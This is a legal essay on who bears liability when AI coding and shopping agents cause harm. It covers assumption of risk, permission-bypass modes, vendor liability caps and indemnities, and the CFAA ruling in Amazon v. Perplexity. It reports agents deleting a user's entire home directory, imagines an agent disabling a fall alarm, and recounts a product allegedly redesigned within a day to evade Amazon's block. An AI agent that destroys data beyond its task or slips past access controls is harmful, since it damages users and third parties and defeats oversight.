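James Murphy fell and broke his kneecap on the Flopper, a sloped moving belt at Coney Island. His party had watched other people tumble before joining in. In *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co* (1929), the New York Court of Appeals overturned the jury's verdict for him and ordered a new trial. Judge Cardozo wrote that people who take part in such a sport accept its dangers "so far as they are obvious and necessary". Falling was the point of the ride, and the name above the gate was a warning.

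Cardozo also said the case would be different if the danger were obscure, or so serious that visitors would assume the park had taken precautions against it. Murphy testified that he had landed on bare wood where there should have been padding. That would have been a hidden defect, but his case had gone to the jury on the theory that the belt jerked. In *Reinzi v. Tilyou*, decided the same year, the same court let riders thrown from an amusement park's horses keep their damages. Being thrown off was not part of the fun, and the riders had seen others stay on safely and had been assured that the ride was safe.

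The modern version of the doctrine comes from the California Supreme Court's *Knight v. Jewett* (1992). Kendra Knight was playing touch football at a Super Bowl party and told Michael Jewett not to play so rough or she would stop. On the next play he knocked her over and stepped on her hand, and she eventually lost a finger. The court ruled for Jewett, holding that players owe each other a duty not to cause injury intentionally or recklessly, but no duty to avoid the ordinary carelessness that comes with the game.

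Under primary assumption of risk, the defendant owes no duty to protect the claimant from a risk inherent in the activity. The name is misleading because the claimant's knowledge of the risk doesn't matter. The court used skiing as an example. A resort has no duty to remove moguls, the bumps on a ski run, so even a novice who falls on one has no claim. But the resort must take care to keep its towropes safe, and a skier who knows the resort has neglected them in the past can still sue when one fails.

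Secondary assumption of risk occurs when the defendant breaches a duty and the claimant knowingly faces the resulting danger, as when a skier knows of the danger and skis anyway. When contributory negligence was the general rule, courts had little need to distinguish this from primary assumption of risk, since the claimant lost either way. After California adopted comparative fault, a complete bar for secondary assumption of risk would have left the claimant with the whole loss even though both parties were at fault. Some lower courts had kept the bar only for claimants who acted reasonably, so those claimants recovered nothing while claimants who acted unreasonably recovered something.

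Justice Kennard argued in dissent that people who knowingly take a risk impliedly consent to it. The court answered that all drivers know other drivers can be careless, but they don't consent to being hit. It merged secondary assumption of risk into comparative fault, as many other states have done. When jurors divide the blame, they may still consider a voluntary decision to do something unusually risky, even if the decision was reasonable.

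Some states still treat secondary assumption of risk as a complete defence. Georgia does so despite having comparative fault. Maryland and Virginia, which keep contributory negligence, do too. A user's actual knowledge of the risk matters most in those states.

### Unwanted deletion as an inherent risk

The best outcome for a vendor would be a ruling that unwanted deletion is an inherent risk of using agents, as moguls are of skiing. The user would then lose in California too, whether or not they knew of the risk.

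I doubt a court would go that far. The doctrine mostly covers sports, some hazardous jobs and recreation such as the bumper cars in the California Supreme Court's *Nalwa v. Cedar Fair* (2012). Danger is often part of the appeal of those activities, but the risk of losing files is not part of the appeal of a coding agent. Even in sport, the defence has limits. The California Court of Appeal's *Branco v. Kearny Moto Park, Inc* (1995) held that a bicycle track had a duty not to use jumps whose design created an extreme risk of injury.

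If a court applied the doctrine, it would have to decide which risks the vendor could remove without spoiling the product. The risk of a bad edit to a project file seems inherent, since an agent that never edited anything would be useless. The risk of deleting the user's whole home directory seems less inherent. Bypass mode still prompts the user before running that command, and Anthropic describes the prompt as "a circuit breaker against model error". The vendor could reply that no such check can be complete. In tamnd's *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac*, a Hacker News thread, one programmer pointed out that an agent can delete files through a line of Python as easily as through the usual command.

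### What the flag proves

Secondary assumption of risk requires knowledge of the specific risk and a voluntary choice to face it. Where courts still treat it as a separate defence, the vendor generally has to show that the user actually knew the danger existed and roughly how serious it was, not just that the user should have known.

Someone who types `--dangerously-skip-permissions` knows there is some danger. The flag's name is a less informative warning than the sign above the Flopper, because it doesn't identify what might go wrong. Willison quoted a version of Anthropic's documentation that warned of data loss, system corruption and data exfiltration. A user who had read that page would struggle to deny knowing that files outside the project were at risk.

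Users' own statements are even better evidence. The blog post *Agentics* describes making the flag automatic after its writer tired of approving file reads, and describes a new fear that Claude would one day delete everything on the computer. A commenter in the Hacker News thread ran several agents this way and was "fine with eventually suffering some pain", an admission that would strongly support a vendor's defense. Another commenter used the flag for more than 60 hours a week and had never seen anything close to such an accident. That user had heard of the danger but seems to have thought it negligible, so a jury could fairly be asked whether they knew how serious it was.

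The choice to turn off permission prompts is usually voluntary. Several people in the thread found agents close to unusable with prompts on, but the choice is still voluntary if the user could have set up a container instead.

### The December 2025 home-directory report

The Hacker News discussion began with an unverified report by a Reddit user that an agent cleaning up an old project on a Mac had erased its user's home directory. The incident raises the question of how far a user's acceptance of risk extends. One Hacker News commenter didn't believe the report, reasoning that somebody able to read an agent's logs would have kept backups.

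Many readers assumed that the user had set the "dangerously" flag. A copy of the post, *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, doesn't say so, and a commenter under the copy wrote only that this was "probably" what happened. If the user instead approved the command without reading it, the user was careless but did not accept the risk, because a person who doesn't notice a danger hasn't agreed to it.

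Suppose, though, that the user did set the flag. Three different risks are then in play.

Anyone who asks an agent to clean up a project folder and turns off the approval prompts knows that it may delete the wrong files there, and so accepts the risk of losing them.

The second risk is losing everything on the machine, including the desktop, documents and stored passwords. A user who had read Anthropic's warning probably accepted that risk too. A user who knew only the flag's name could rely on Cardozo's exception for dangers so serious that people assume someone has guarded against them. Someone asking an agent to tidy one old project would quite naturally assume that.

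The third is a defect in the product. A vendor can say that the user accepted the risk of the model getting a path wrong, because the flag exposes users to that kind of error. But if the program around the model was supposed to ask before deleting a home directory and didn't, the missing prompt is like Murphy's missing padding, and the user had not accepted that risk. If the user's version had no such check, the user would have to argue that a reasonable design needed one. Either argument would fail if the user had known about the check and turned it off.

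### Employers, defaults and click-through warnings

An employee may have no real choice about the setting. Another commenter under the copied post complained that workplaces require staff to use the tool while their IT policies restrict how staff can access it. In the English case *Smith v Baker* (1891), a labourer kept drilling in a railway cutting although he knew a crane was swinging stones overhead, and one fell on him. The House of Lords held that staying at work with knowledge of the danger did not amount to accepting it, so his employer could not use the defence.

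It is less clear that this helps an employee who sues the vendor. Under section 496E of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a choice is involuntary if the *defendant's* wrongdoing left the claimant no reasonable alternative, and here the employer, not the vendor, removed the alternative. An employee who lost personal files might therefore defeat the employer's defence more easily than the vendor's. The employer can't claim that anyone forced it, since its own managers chose the mode.

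Users may not have chosen auto mode if it was on by default. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans, as it already was in Claude Code. New users who never open the settings haven't voluntarily given up the prompts, because they never saw them. They also have Anthropic's assurance that the mode is at least as safe as manual review, which puts them closer to the riders in *Reinzi* than to Murphy. Someone who accepted a one-time offer to switch did choose the mode, but relied on the same assurance.

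Some users grant permissions without understanding what they allow. As of June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic found that many of these rules covered a whole programming language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent run anything. A user who approved "Python" to stop the interruptions may not have known that this included deleting a disk. A user who didn't know may have been careless, but did not assume the risk.

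According to Composio's *Claude Code's --dangerously-skip-permissions*, the first interactive session in bypass mode displays a warning and asks the user to accept responsibility for what the agent does. The program saves the answer, so the warning normally appears only once. A click is good evidence that the user saw the warning but weaker evidence that they understood it. It is weaker still if the accident happens a year later, or if a colleague clicked while setting up the machine. The user's acceptance of responsibility may also count as a contract term, which raises separate questions about written waivers. In England, under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, consumers do not voluntarily accept a risk merely by agreeing to a term that excludes a business's liability for negligence.

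### Deciding in advance what to lose

*--dangerously-skip-permissions*, a January 2026 post on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI safety, suggests a more deliberate way of accepting these risks. It says that people who worry about AI safety often let coding agents run without restrictions, and considers this a bad standard. It allows that readers who are content with a small chance of losing all their files may take that risk, but says they should explicitly define the loss as acceptable.

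Being explicit matters because the danger can grow even if the user's habits don't change. If models improve a little every couple of months, someone who settled on a set-up a year ago may now be running something much riskier without noticing. The author also distrusts simply weighing benefits against risks, because the benefits are concrete and the risks are invisible until something goes wrong. The post recommends setting hard limits on how much damage the agent can do, then being as productive as possible within them.

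This advice is sensible and fits the legal requirement that a person know of the specific risk. A note that reads "I accept losing the files on this laptop" would be strong evidence against a user who sued over those files, but weak evidence that the user had accepted the theft of money from a bank account or the behaviour of a much more capable model released later.

Awkwardly, in states like Georgia, a user who thinks carefully about a risk and writes it down may lose the whole claim, while one who never considered it loses only part of it for carelessness. In practice, the careful user has less to sue over because they decided beforehand what losses they could accept.

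### Risks to other people

The LessWrong post refers to *your* files. A user can accept the risk of losing their own photographs, but cannot accept that risk on behalf of a client whose records are on the same laptop. If the agent deletes both, the user's acceptance may defeat their claim against the vendor for the photographs. It is not a defense to the client's claim, and may help the client by showing that the user knew the danger.

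A client can accept the risk only for itself. If it knows what could happen and tells a freelancer to run the agent on its live database without approval prompts because the work is urgent, the freelancer has a defence against the client. That defence does not apply to claims by the client's customers if the agent leaks their details.

A German court refused to let readers' caution excuse harm to the companies they were reading about. In January 2026, Google's AI search summaries linked two related publishing companies to scams and subscription traps, drawing on a warning about unconnected businesses. Google argued that readers could check the linked pages and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. On May 28, a Munich regional court issued an interim injunction against most of the statements (LG München I, 2026).

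The court accepted that this might be true of readers, but held that their ability to disprove a statement through further research does not normally excuse whoever made it. The summary read as a complete answer, and nothing in it suggested that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if readers had to check every link anyway.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, thinks the principle extends to any company that places a generative system between itself and the public. That may be too broad a reading, since the decision is an interim one by a regional court and Google said it would appeal (Tech Times, *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable*, 2026). The case also wasn't about assumption of risk or negligence. The publishers wanted an injunction, which requires no fault under German law, and the court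 treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

The people harmed are still in much the same position. The publishers had no say in whether readers trusted the summary, just as a client usually has no say in which flag a freelancer types. The argument that someone could have checked is even weaker when an agent deletes files. A sceptical reader who followed the links might have spared the publishers some harm, but a client's files may already be gone by the time the client learns that the agent ran without permission prompts.

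## What vendor terms of service shift to the user

A user can also accept a risk in writing, and almost everyone who runs a commercial agent has done this by agreeing to the vendor's terms of service. A written term can defeat a claim even if the user never knew of the particular danger, unlike implied acceptance. Vendors' terms make the user responsible for the agent, disclaim warranties (promises about how well the product works) and cap what the vendor will pay. Many also contain an indemnity, which is the user's promise to cover the vendor's losses when somebody else sues the vendor.

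### The terms now in force

Cursor's terms deal most directly with auto-approve mode. Under the *Terms of Service* between Anysphere, Cursor's maker, and individual users, anyone who turns on automatic execution agrees that they are "assuming all risks", including data loss, and are responsible for safeguards, testing and monitoring. Anysphere's *Master Services Agreement* has the same clause for companies. Neither document is dated, but ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to online terms, recorded on August 14 that Cursor had replaced arbitration with lawsuits in two Texas counties.

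OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make users responsible for what "dots" (OpenAI's autonomous agents) "and related agentic features" do on their behalf, including purchases. Users must provide "oversight appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", which includes reviewing actions. ConductAtlas dates these duties to September 30. It is unclear whether they cover Codex, because the section on Codex deals only with open-source licences. The service terms supplement OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since January 1 for individuals outside Europe, and a separate agreement for businesses.

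The contract for Claude Code and Cowork depends on the plan. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to the Free, Pro and Max plans, and its commercial terms to the API and the Team and Enterprise plans. In the United States, the *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), effective October 8, 2025, make users responsible for "all Actions". The *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas dates to June 17, 2025, make the customer responsible for all activity under its account.

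Where the table below gives two figures for a cap, the greater one applies. The row for OpenAI's business customers uses the May 2025 version of the agreement. A newer version took effect in January 2026 and, according to ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap*, still contains exceptions to the cap.

| Terms | What the user must check | Cap on the vendor's liability | Claims the user must cover |
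|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, US consumers | Confirm actions independently before relying on them | 6 months' fees or $100 | Any related to their use of the service |
| Anthropic, commercial | Evaluate outputs, with human review where appropriate | 12 months' fees | Those over the customer's inputs or prohibited uses |
| OpenAI, individuals outside Europe | Oversee agents in proportion to the stakes | 12 months' fees or $100 | None, unless the user is a business |
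| OpenAI, business | Evaluate outputs and oversee agents | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Those over its content, its applications or a breach of the agreement |
| Cursor, individuals | Evaluate suggestions and provide safeguards for automatic execution | 6 months' fees or $100 | Those over misuse, a breach of the terms or their inputs |

All of these vendors supply their products "as is", meaning without a promise that they will work. The business agreements for Cursor and OpenAI make one exception that individual subscribers don't get, a warranty that the service will substantially match its documentation. If the documentation described a prompt before the agent deleted a home directory and no prompt appeared, a company could sue for breach of that warranty.

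Google's general terms effective May 2024 capped its liability at $200 or 12 months' fees. ConductAtlas quotes a clause that requires business users to indemnify Google. GitHub's general terms of November 2020, which covered individual accounts, set no dollar cap, but they excluded liability for lost data and required users to indemnify GitHub for claims arising from their use of the service.

The open-source agent OpenClaw comes with the MIT licence, which supplies the software "as is" and excludes all liability for its authors. The licence doesn't require users to supervise the agent, and it contains no indemnity. But the model OpenClaw runs on may come from a vendor with its own terms.

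### A $100,000 loss on a $240 subscription

For example, if a subscriber has paid $20 a month for the past year and a defective agent destroys data worth $100,000, OpenAI's cap would limit the claim to $240. Anthropic's consumer cap and Cursor's cap, which count only payments from the previous six months, would limit it to $120. If the subscriber had instead paid the $240 in one payment eight months before the accident, Anthropic or Cursor would owe at most $100.

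The subscriber might not receive even that much. OpenAI's terms and Anthropic's commercial terms both exclude damages for lost data before the cap applies. Anthropic's US consumer terms purport to exclude direct damages as well. For trial versions of its business products, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* set the cap at the lesser of $1,000 and 12 months' fees.

The cap also makes the division of fault almost irrelevant. Under a valid $120 cap, a California subscriber who was 60% at fault would receive the same $120 as one who was blameless. A subscriber who sues therefore needs to defeat the cap before trying to prove that the vendor was mostly to blame.

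### Challenging the terms in American courts

A user might first argue that they never agreed to the terms. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court held that licence terms did not bind people who had clicked a button to download free software when the terms appeared only further down the page. In *Berman v. Freedom Financial* (2022), another federal appeals court required reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and an action that clearly shows agreement. Clicking "I agree" beside a visible link to the terms usually meets that test, even if the user never reads them.

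Later changes to the terms are easier to challenge. Under Anysphere's terms, changes take effect as soon as the company posts them. But in *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), a federal appeals court held that revised terms posted on a website did not bind a customer who had no notice of them. A Cursor user who signed up before August 2026 might therefore dispute which version applies.

Courts often enforce even a very low liability cap once a user has agreed to it. In *Mortenson v. Timberline* (2000), a construction company used software to prepare a bid, and a bug the vendor already knew about made the bid $1.95 million too low. Washington's Supreme Court still enforced the licence term limiting the company's recovery to the price of the software, and rejected the company's argument that the limit was unconscionable.

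California courts will refuse to enforce a term as unconscionable only if both the bargaining process and the term itself were unfair. A take-it-or-leave-it contract makes the process somewhat unfair, and recovering $120 for a $100,000 loss looks harsh. The vendor will answer that nobody could expect $100,000 of insurance with a $20 subscription. Businesses will probably lose this argument. A consumer with a physical injury has a stronger argument, because under section 2-719 of the Uniform Commercial Code, limiting damages for injuries from consumer goods is presumptively unconscionable. The consumer would still have to persuade the court to treat the software as goods.

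A cap is also weaker if the vendor was grossly negligent. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), a disabled girl drowned at a summer camp after her mother signed a release. California's Supreme Court held that such a release generally cannot cover gross negligence, which it described as a "want of even scant care" or an extreme departure from ordinary conduct. A vendor that knew its agent could wipe whole drives and kept selling it for months without a warning or a fix might be grossly negligent, but one that was working on a fix when the accident happened probably would not be.

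*Santa Barbara* concerned a complete release, so a vendor could argue that it doesn't apply to a cap, which still lets the user recover some damages. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the same court held that California law forbids capping damages for wilful injury, just as it forbids excluding them entirely. But it let parties limit damages for a pure breach of contract. This matters for agents because the economic loss rule often leaves a user with only a contract claim, against which a cap is most enforceable.

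If Texas law governs Cursor's current terms, users have another argument. Under *Dresser v. Page Petroleum* (1993), a clause that releases a company from its own negligence must do so expressly and conspicuously. The automatic-execution clause does not mention Anysphere's negligence, so it may not bar a claim that the company built the feature carelessly. Anysphere would then rely on its liability cap, and Texas courts disagree about whether the same requirements apply to caps.

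Consumer statutes may preserve some claims. California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act voids any waiver of a consumer's right to sue over deceptive advertising. It protects only people who buy for personal or household purposes, so it would not have helped PocketOS with its complaint about Cursor's "Destructive Guardrails".

### English and EU limits

English consumers have stronger protection. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, paid digital content must be of satisfactory quality, and the seller cannot contract out of that duty. Under section 46, if the content damages a consumer's device or other files and reasonable care would have prevented the damage, the seller must repair it or pay compensation. Any cap on that compensation must pass the Act's fairness test. This remedy would fit a case in which a defective agent deleted a consumer's family photographs.

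Anthropic and OpenAI have adapted their terms for consumers in the UK and Europe. For UK consumers, Anthropic accepts responsibility for foreseeable loss that its breach or negligence causes, and drops the indemnity from the liability section. It keeps a cap of six months' fees or £100, except where the law forbids one. The version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for the European Economic Area has a similar cap in euros. In its *Europe Terms of Use*, which also cover the UK, OpenAI promises reasonable skill and care and sets no fixed cap or indemnity for consumers. The cap and indemnity return if the customer uses the service for business, so a freelancer who loses a client's database is again limited to recovering $240.

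English businesses can use the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 to challenge limits on a vendor's liability. The Act forbids a company to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and it requires other liability limits in standard terms to be reasonable. In *St Albans v International Computers* (1996), faulty software overstated a council's population, so the council set a local tax too low. The courts held the supplier's £100,000 liability cap unreasonable, partly because the supplier had £50 million of insurance and much greater bargaining power.

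An AI vendor's customer may be unable to use that precedent. California law governs OpenAI's terms for business use, and Anthropic's commercial terms require British customers to arbitrate in Dublin under Irish law. The 1977 Act overrides a choice of foreign law only in limited circumstances, such as when the vendor imposed that choice mainly to evade the Act.

Article 15 of the EU's new Product Liability Directive bars a manufacturer from limiting or excluding its liability to an injured person by contract. If the directive covers the family's lost photographs, the €100 cap has no effect on that claim. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may protect volunteers who work on an agent like OpenClaw, but the exemption does not cover a company that builds the same code into a commercial product.

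### Third parties and the final bill

A contract generally binds only the people who made it. If a freelancer's agent erases a client's database, the client has not agreed to Anthropic's liability cap, so any claim it has against the freelancer or Anthropic can be for the full loss. A freelancer who wants to limit their liability to the client has to put a cap in their own contract with the client.

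The client can still use the vendor's terms as evidence. A user who agreed to review an agent's actions, then left it running overnight with a database key, will find it hard to deny knowing that the agent needed supervision. But the vendor wrote that duty to protect itself, so a court should not treat every breach of it as carelessness towards the client.

An indemnity can also change who ends up paying for a third party's claim. Suppose an agent disables an elderly relative's fall alarm, and a jury awards $100,000, with 70% of the fault on the user and 30% on Anthropic. If each pays its own share, the user owes $70,000 and Anthropic owes $30,000. But Anthropic's US consumer indemnity requires the user to cover claims related to the use of the agent's actions, so Anthropic could ask the user to reimburse its $30,000 and its legal fees. The cap applies only to what Anthropic owes the user,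 so the amount the user could owe under the indemnity is unlimited.

The user would have a good defense, because California courts usually do not read a general indemnity as covering the vendor's own active negligence, and Anthropic's clause does not mention Anthropic's own negligence. The user could also argue that such a clause is unconscionable in a consumer contract. OpenAI avoids the issue by requiring an indemnity only from businesses.

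Cursor's indemnity is narrower but could still apply to someone who uses automatic execution. It covers claims that arise from a breach of the terms, which require the user to provide safeguards. Anysphere could therefore argue that running the agent without a sandbox was a breach and that the user must pay for the resulting lawsuit.

The vendors' promises to business customers are much narrower. They cover intellectual-property claims, such as a complaint that the agent copied someone's code, but not deleted data or injuries. OpenAI also withdraws its indemnity for outputs if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant safety features. It is doubtful that a permission prompt is relevant to a copyright claim, but a company that runs its agents in bypass mode should expect OpenAI to argue that it is.

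### Terms of the websites an agent visits

An agent can also cause its user to breach contracts with other companies, since many websites forbid automated access. Anthropic's consumer terms ban access "through a bot, script, or otherwise" unless the company allows it, so a subscriber whose third-party agent logs in to Claude without permission may break those terms.

The website first has to show that the user agreed to its terms. This is easy if the user created the account that the agent uses, but it is also possible without an account. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a company's software repeatedly collected data from a website that displayed its terms with every result. A federal appeals court held that the company had accepted the terms by continuing to collect the data while knowing about them. A user who has never seen the site is in a stronger position, unless the agent clicked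 "I agree". That click may bind the user because the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, allows software to form a contract even if no person reviewed its actions.

The website must then prove its loss, and a few visits by one person's agent rarely cause much, so the website is more likely to close the account than to sue. Large-scale data collection is riskier. The data company hiQ agreed to a $500,000 judgment in 2022 after a court found that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. X's terms of November 2024 set damages in advance at $15,000 for every million posts accessed beyond the permitted number. A court might treat that figure as a penalty and refuse to enforce it, and some judges have held that copyright law overrides contract claims about copying public posts. Breaking a website's terms may raise a separate question under computer-misuse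 law.

### Should these terms decide who pays?

One argument for enforcing the terms is that they keep prices down. If one subscriber in 1,000 lost $100,000 each year, covering those losses in full would add $100 to every $240 subscription. (These figures are also illustrative.) Customers who run an agent on a spare laptop would subsidise those who give theirs access to live databases. Customers can also check what is on their machines and whether a backup exists, but the vendor cannot. Those who want more protection can keep the prompts on, buy insurance or, if they are large enough, negotiate a higher cap.

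This argument is persuasive for a company with a lawyer and a security team, but much less so for an individual. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked visitors to online software shops and found that only one or two in 1,000 opened the licence. Birhane (2026) analysed six generative AI services' terms from an EU consumer's perspective and raised new concerns about responsibility, liability and rights. Reading the terms would give an individual little choice anyway, because the main vendors' liability caps differ by only about $120 for a $20 subscription. The vendor also knows things its customers don't, such as how often its automatic checker misses a dangerous command.

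The terms can also conflict with the product. Anthropic tells users in its consumer terms not to rely on actions without confirming them independently. Auto mode, the default for most of these users, lets many actions run before anyone could confirm them. A court could reasonably give little weight to a duty that the vendor's default setting discourages people from performing.

Loyal Agents, a research project that compared AI companies' terms, points out that companies building agents on another vendor's model can accept limited duties to their customers even when the vendor disclaims them. An agent company could, for instance, promise to restore deleted files or pay up to $10,000. That would cover many ordinary accidents without making the company insure every customer's live database.

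## Computer-misuse law and agents that enter systems without permission

Breaking a website's terms is usually a contract matter, but entering a computer without permission can be a crime. The main American statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of the federal criminal code. Prosecutors enforce it, and victims can also sue under it, though they must usually show losses of at least $5,000 within a year. Because some violations carry years in prison, a user whose agent enters someone else's system without permission may fear this statute more than a negligence claim.

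Whether the CFAA applies depends on who accessed the computer and what that person intended. A federal appeals court has addressed who accessed the computer for one kind of agent. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, knew of no ruling on how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

### Permission to enter a computer

In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database that his department allowed him to search only for police work. The Supreme Court held that he had not violated the CFAA, because his login entitled him to see the record and his reason for looking was irrelevant. On this view, permission is a gate that is either up or down for a particular person and a particular part of a system. The Court wrote that the opposite reading would have criminalised "a breathtaking amount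 of commonplace computer activity" (quoted in Wu, 2026, *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*). It left open whether only technical barriers count as gates, or whether contracts and policies can too.

*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) concerned a company that let people manage several social networks from one page. Facebook users gave the company access to their accounts, and it used that access to send messages through Facebook. Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it, but the company carried on. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that from then on the company needed Facebook's permission as well as the users'. The court added that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA).

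The law could treat an agent that logs in to a user's account as the user's browser or as an outside company. If the agent counts as the user's browser, the user's permission determines whether its access is authorized. If it counts as an outside company, the website can withdraw permission by sending a letter.

### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser called Comet, which runs on the user's computer. It includes an agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon while the user is logged in. The user tells the Assistant what to find. According to a passage of the court's opinion quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. The user's browser then requests the next page from Amazon. *Amazon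 loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the court found the clearest account of this design in a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), a digital-rights group, and its allies. According to that brief, Perplexity's servers never directly contact Amazon's.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the CFAA and California's equivalent statute. Amazon says it had told Perplexity that Comet's agent was not allowed in its store. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, the complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version designed to evade it.

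On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, an order that applies until the case is decided. Following the reasoning of *Power Ventures*, she found that Amazon would probably succeed because it had not authorised Perplexity's access, even though its customers had (Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026)). The order barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained that way, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026)).

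At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers, according to a news report on Stockopedia. This comparison favoured Amazon, because a friend who borrows a house key does enter the house.

The court rejected it on August 4. Judge Milan Smith's opinion, with which Tung and the third judge agreed, reasoned as follows:

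1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a person.
2. The Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it cannot be the one that accesses Amazon.
3. To access a computer is to enter it. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but on the evidence so far its servers do not communicate with Amazon's.
4. The user is therefore the one who accesses Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

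According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the court thought *Power Ventures* was different because that company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook. The court in that earlier case had also assumed, without discussion, that the company had accessed Facebook. A closer precedent was *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), in which a district court declined to hold a company liable for a browser extension that passively collected data already sent to users' computers. The Assistant is more active than that extension, but Ropes & Gray considers the lack of direct contact between servers decisive.

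The California claim failed for the same reason, although the state's statute defines access more broadly and also covers a person who causes access. This part of the ruling is less convincing, because Perplexity's instructions arguably cause the browser to open Amazon's pages, even if the instructions travel through the user's computer.

Perplexity also won on the other requirements for an injunction. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best product or price for a customer, but the court found this evidence of harm weak and abstract.

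### What the ruling means for users

A ruling that the user accesses the website protects the vendor by making the user the potential defendant instead. The judges saw some of this risk and worried that Amazon's theory could make users criminally liable for conspiring with Perplexity or helping it, just because they had asked an agent to shop. They relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

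Their own reading leaves users better off, but not fully safe. Amazon's customers have working passwords, so under *Van Buren* they have authorized access, and breaking the terms of use is not enough for a violation. In comments added to McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman nevertheless asks whether Amazon could now bring computer-misuse claims against the users. The court hints at an answer only in a footnote, where it says that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

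A website might try to strengthen such a claim by warning users directly. In September Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse and displayed a message that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" violated its conditions (Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). A customer who reads this message and tells the agent to get around the block is in a position a little like that of Power Ventures after it received Facebook's letter.

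But Facebook had told Power Ventures to stay out altogether, whereas Amazon objects only to the tool and leaves the customer's account open. Wu argues that such a block limits how an authorised person may enter, and so is closer to the police department's policy in *Van Buren* than to a locked gate. Wu is probably right, but the argument would not help someone who had an agent open a new account in a false name after Amazon closed the original.

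### Limits of the ruling, and later proceedings

The decision covers one product and rests on incomplete evidence. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win, and a trial could establish different facts. The court expressly left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort for what the Assistant does. It also left open whether a company with more control over its agent could be the one gaining entry.

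That last point could soon matter more than the ruling itself, because many agents run on the vendor's computers and contact websites from there. Wu gives the example of ChatGPT's agent, which works on its own virtual computer, and argues that a person's liability for a federal crime shouldn't depend on which machine the software uses. Wu would presume that an agent carrying out its user's task has the user's permission to enter. The website could rebut the presumption by showing that the vendor had used the session for its own purposes, such as a separate commercial project.

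A rule that an agent inherits its user's permission would be more stable for shopping agents. It is less useful when an agent breaks into an area its user has no right to enter, because the user has no permission to pass on.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents" (MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). A software trade group supported the request, saying the panel had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control and created "profound uncertainty" about when an agent's operator is responsible for its actions (MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026)). The court denied the request on September 10 (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

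The case then went back to the district court. Constantin reports that on September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint alleging that Perplexity had told the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers did. If Amazon can prove that the servers did more than the judges believed, the third step of the judges' reasoning may no longer hold. A timeline updated on November 29 lists no further ruling (Everything-PR's *Ninth Circuit Sides With Perplexity Over Amazon* (2026)).

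### What the defendant must have intended

According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), Perplexity also argued that any intent to enter Amazon's password-protected pages belonged to the user, who directed the Assistant. The court did not need to decide whose intent it was. That question would be easy in an ordinary shopping case, since someone who asks an agent to buy soap on Amazon intends to enter Amazon.

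Intent is difficult to establish when an agent enters a system its user never mentioned. Four parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) could apply, and each requires less knowledge of the harm than the last.

| Provision | What the defendant must do deliberately | What must follow | State of mind about the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1030(a)(5)(A) | Knowingly send a program, code or command | Damage to a computer, without authorisation | Intent |
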